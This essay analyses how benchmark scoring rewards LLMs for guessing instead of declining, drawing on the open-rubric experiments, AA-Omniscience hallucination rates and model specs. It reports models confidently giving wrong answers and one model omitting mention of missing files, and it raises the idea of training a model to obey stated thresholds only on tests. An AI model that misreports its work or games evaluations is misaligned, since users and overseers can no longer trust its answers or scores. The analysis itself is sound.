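Developers advertise new models with benchmark scores, and on most benchmarks a model that declines a question loses the chance to score by guessing. This creates the same incentive as the binary reward, but it affects the choice between models. A company that trains for caution can expect lower published scores, as well as complaints from users who dislike refusals.

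### How the main tests score "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at four well-known leaderboards that together drew on ten different tests. Nine of the tests gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine results from several tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test. In SWE-bench, models fix real software faults, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

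The exception was WildBench, in which a language model gives replies to real users' requests a score out of ten. Under its instructions, the model should give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" can therefore score below a reply that is partly made up.

Some tests reward doubt, but they rarely count towards the main rankings. HELM's full collection includes a test of social bias called BBQ, where the right answer is often that nobody can tell. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. BBQ counts towards HELM's safety leaderboard, which gets less attention than its capabilities leaderboard.

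Some newer tests are stricter about invented facts. Artificial Analysis runs a legal work test that gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This removes the reward for padding a document with invented citations. But a refusal also gets no credit, so it scores no better than a document with a material hallucination.

### Two models that swap places

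The scoring rule can determine which of two models looks better. For example, OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The table shows both models' scores per 100 questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and three different penalties for an error.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Declining everything |
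|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer the newer one. At a penalty of 1 or more, though, both models score lower than a model that never answers.

When Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and the older o4-mini got 20.6%. They then told the models to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini stayed at about 20%, which shows that o4-mini had led because it guessed more readily.

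The two runs also suggest that GPT-5-mini had chosen well when to decline. When instructed to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only 6 more right answers. The extra answers were right roughly 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without the instruction.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A test has an open rubric if each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For example, a question could end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such instructions to existing benchmarks. The questions and answer keys can stay as they are.

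A scoring rule can set the same threshold by penalizing errors or by giving credit for abstaining. A rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error has the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3 points per error. The researchers gave credit for abstaining in their main experiment because they considered that form easier to understand.

One experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without scoring instructions and then with open rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points.

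In each condition, they also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know". Under the open rubric with no penalty for errors, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

The table gives the average score per question, without the check and then with it:

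| | No instructions, penalty 0 | No instructions, penalty 1 | Told the penalty is 0 | Told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

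The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%. With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties.

Like other measures of agreement, the check misses mistakes that the model repeats. Claude Opus 4.5 was still wrong on about 20% of the questions, down from 30%. The check also required two answers and a comparison for every question.

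At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to answer only when more than 75% confident. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often.

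The experiment supports open rubrics in particular less strongly than it first appears to. In the second column, the check also raised every score when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, so penalising errors is enough to make the check worth adopting. The improvement in the third column comes from choosing between two answers rather than abstaining when they disagree.

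Open rubrics separate what a model knows from how readily it guesses. Without instructions, Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 and Grok 4. When all three were told to guess, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Most of the 12-point gap arose because Opus was more willing to decline to answer, which would have lowered its score on an ordinary leaderboard.

### How often released models guess

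Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is the most prominent current test that counts errors against a model. The original version had 6,000 questions, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

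Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 25%, even though it is wrong on only 10% of all questions.

The rates of the leading models in autumn 2026 differ enormously:

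| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The figure for Carbon at medium effort comes from the current version of the test, 1.1.

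The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. It may explain why Carbon has two such different rates, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between companies. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, was 79%, 78% and 77% accurate at its three highest settings, with main scores of 67, 65 and 64. Subtracting each score from the accuracy gives about 12% or 13% wrong answers, so its hallucination rate was about 57% to 59% at all three settings.

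Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, therefore guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. At that rate, it got at most about 2% of all questions wrong.

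With a penalty of 1 point per error, Fable 5.2 comes first, at 67. For the lawyer who loses 5 points for each error, it scores 79 − 60 = 19 points per 100 questions, while Carbon scores at least 33, even if its accuracy is only 45%. A leaderboard that published scores at several penalties would let both kinds of customer choose the model that suits them.

### Has better scoring changed training?

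OpenAI argues that adding hallucination tests won't do much on its own, because hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing, and that the main scoreboards have to change. Nobody has tested this by giving developers different scoreboards and comparing the models they build. The open-rubric experiment showed which of two finished systems a developer would prefer under each score, but it didn't train any models.

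The history of AA-Omniscience is the closest thing to a test. When it launched in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. Its accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate was 88%, so it answered about 40% of the questions wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the same accuracy and hallucination rate. In a spring 2026 version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. By autumn, two of Google's models had reached 4%.

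Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' main scores. Dropping them should have affected hallucination rates much less, because those rates are calculated without correct answers. The fall in Google's hallucination rate from 88% to between 4% and 11% in about a year therefore probably reflects a real change in behaviour, which Google could have made in response to a public score.

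There seems to be no public account of how or why Google did it. The company may have trained its models with a penalty for errors, added a confidence threshold, or used another method. It also had reasons unrelated to benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same scoreboard, but their strongest models still guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

Accuracy scores don't fully determine which models companies release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 although it lost about 9 points on the same test by declining questions. So companies sometimes resist the incentive to train models to guess, and changing how tests are scored would make that easier.

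Penalizing errors doesn't guarantee caution, because a developer can also raise a model's score by teaching it more facts. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on AA-Omniscience this way, even though it still guessed at nearly everything it didn't know. Publishing the hallucination rate separately reveals such guessing, but a low rate doesn't prove good judgement.

A more serious objection to open rubrics is that a developer could train a model to obey a threshold when the question states one, as He and colleagues did, and leave its behaviour unchanged otherwise. The model's benchmark scores would improve, but users would notice no difference because they almost never state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use. Such tests could still penalise errors, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is, since a made-up expansion of an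 abbreviation does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

Scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined also gives a developer no reason to train for hedges. "Possibly Adams, but I'm not sure" is marked wrong if the correct answer is Baker, just as a flat assertion would be. Optimising for such tests would produce more refusals, which users rated below even invented answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to credit phrases such as "I would guess", but their own proposal doesn't.

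### When courts set the penalty

Legal liability could make errors expensive for developers regardless of what benchmarks reward. Voss reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so the company couldn't rely on the protections search engines have for results they only display. A developer with this kind of liability can be sued over a wrong answer, while declining to answer usually only inconveniences the user.

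In other cases, customers have paid for the errors. By June 2026, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references. Losses like these give a developer a reason to change its training only if customers blame the model and switch to a more careful one.

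Liability is also an uneven incentive. It applies to errors that cause provable harm and that someone traces to the model, so it should encourage caution about medicines and named people much more than about minor historical dates. The Munich decision concerned one product in one country, and it is unclear how far other courts will follow it.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both favour honesty about uncertainty. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's description, the Model Spec, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's researchers summarise the December 2025 version as ranking a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

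That ranking doesn't set how sure a model should be before it answers, because any penalty above zero satisfies it. A penalty of 9 puts the confidence threshold at 90%, but a penalty of 0.01 puts it at 1%, so a model that guesses at almost everything still complies.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the new version rests on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This covers uncertainty in actions as well as in answers, so it should apply when GPT-6.2 Astra fails to mention missing files, as it sometimes does.

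In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases. For uncertainty, an easy case would be a question about a stranger's birthday, and a hard one would be a question the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly when it doesn't know what the user will do with the answer.

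Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* puts more emphasis on character and less on rules. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In the version published in January 2026, the company asked Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. That is close to researchers' definition of calibration, but it leaves open when a model should decline to answer.

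OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

The AA-Omniscience results suggest a large shortfall but can't establish its size. A rate of 59% means that GPT-6.2 Astra usually gives an answer when it lacks the right one, but it doesn't show whether the model presented that answer as a fact or as a guess. A clearly marked guess would be consistent with both documents. Google's low rates don't establish good calibration either, since a model can decline often and still sound too sure of the answers it gives.

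OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec, but its method is unlikely to detect poor calibration. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested 225 of the Spec's clauses with 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7 using the Spec and a short marking guide, and scores of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the highest result came from a model grading its own replies.

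Guo and Wolfe report that honesty and transparency improved but give no separate figure for uncertainty. With fewer than three conversations per clause, such a figure would mean little. A grader that reads one reply at a time can tell whether that reply contains a hedge, but not whether the model's hedges match how often it is right.
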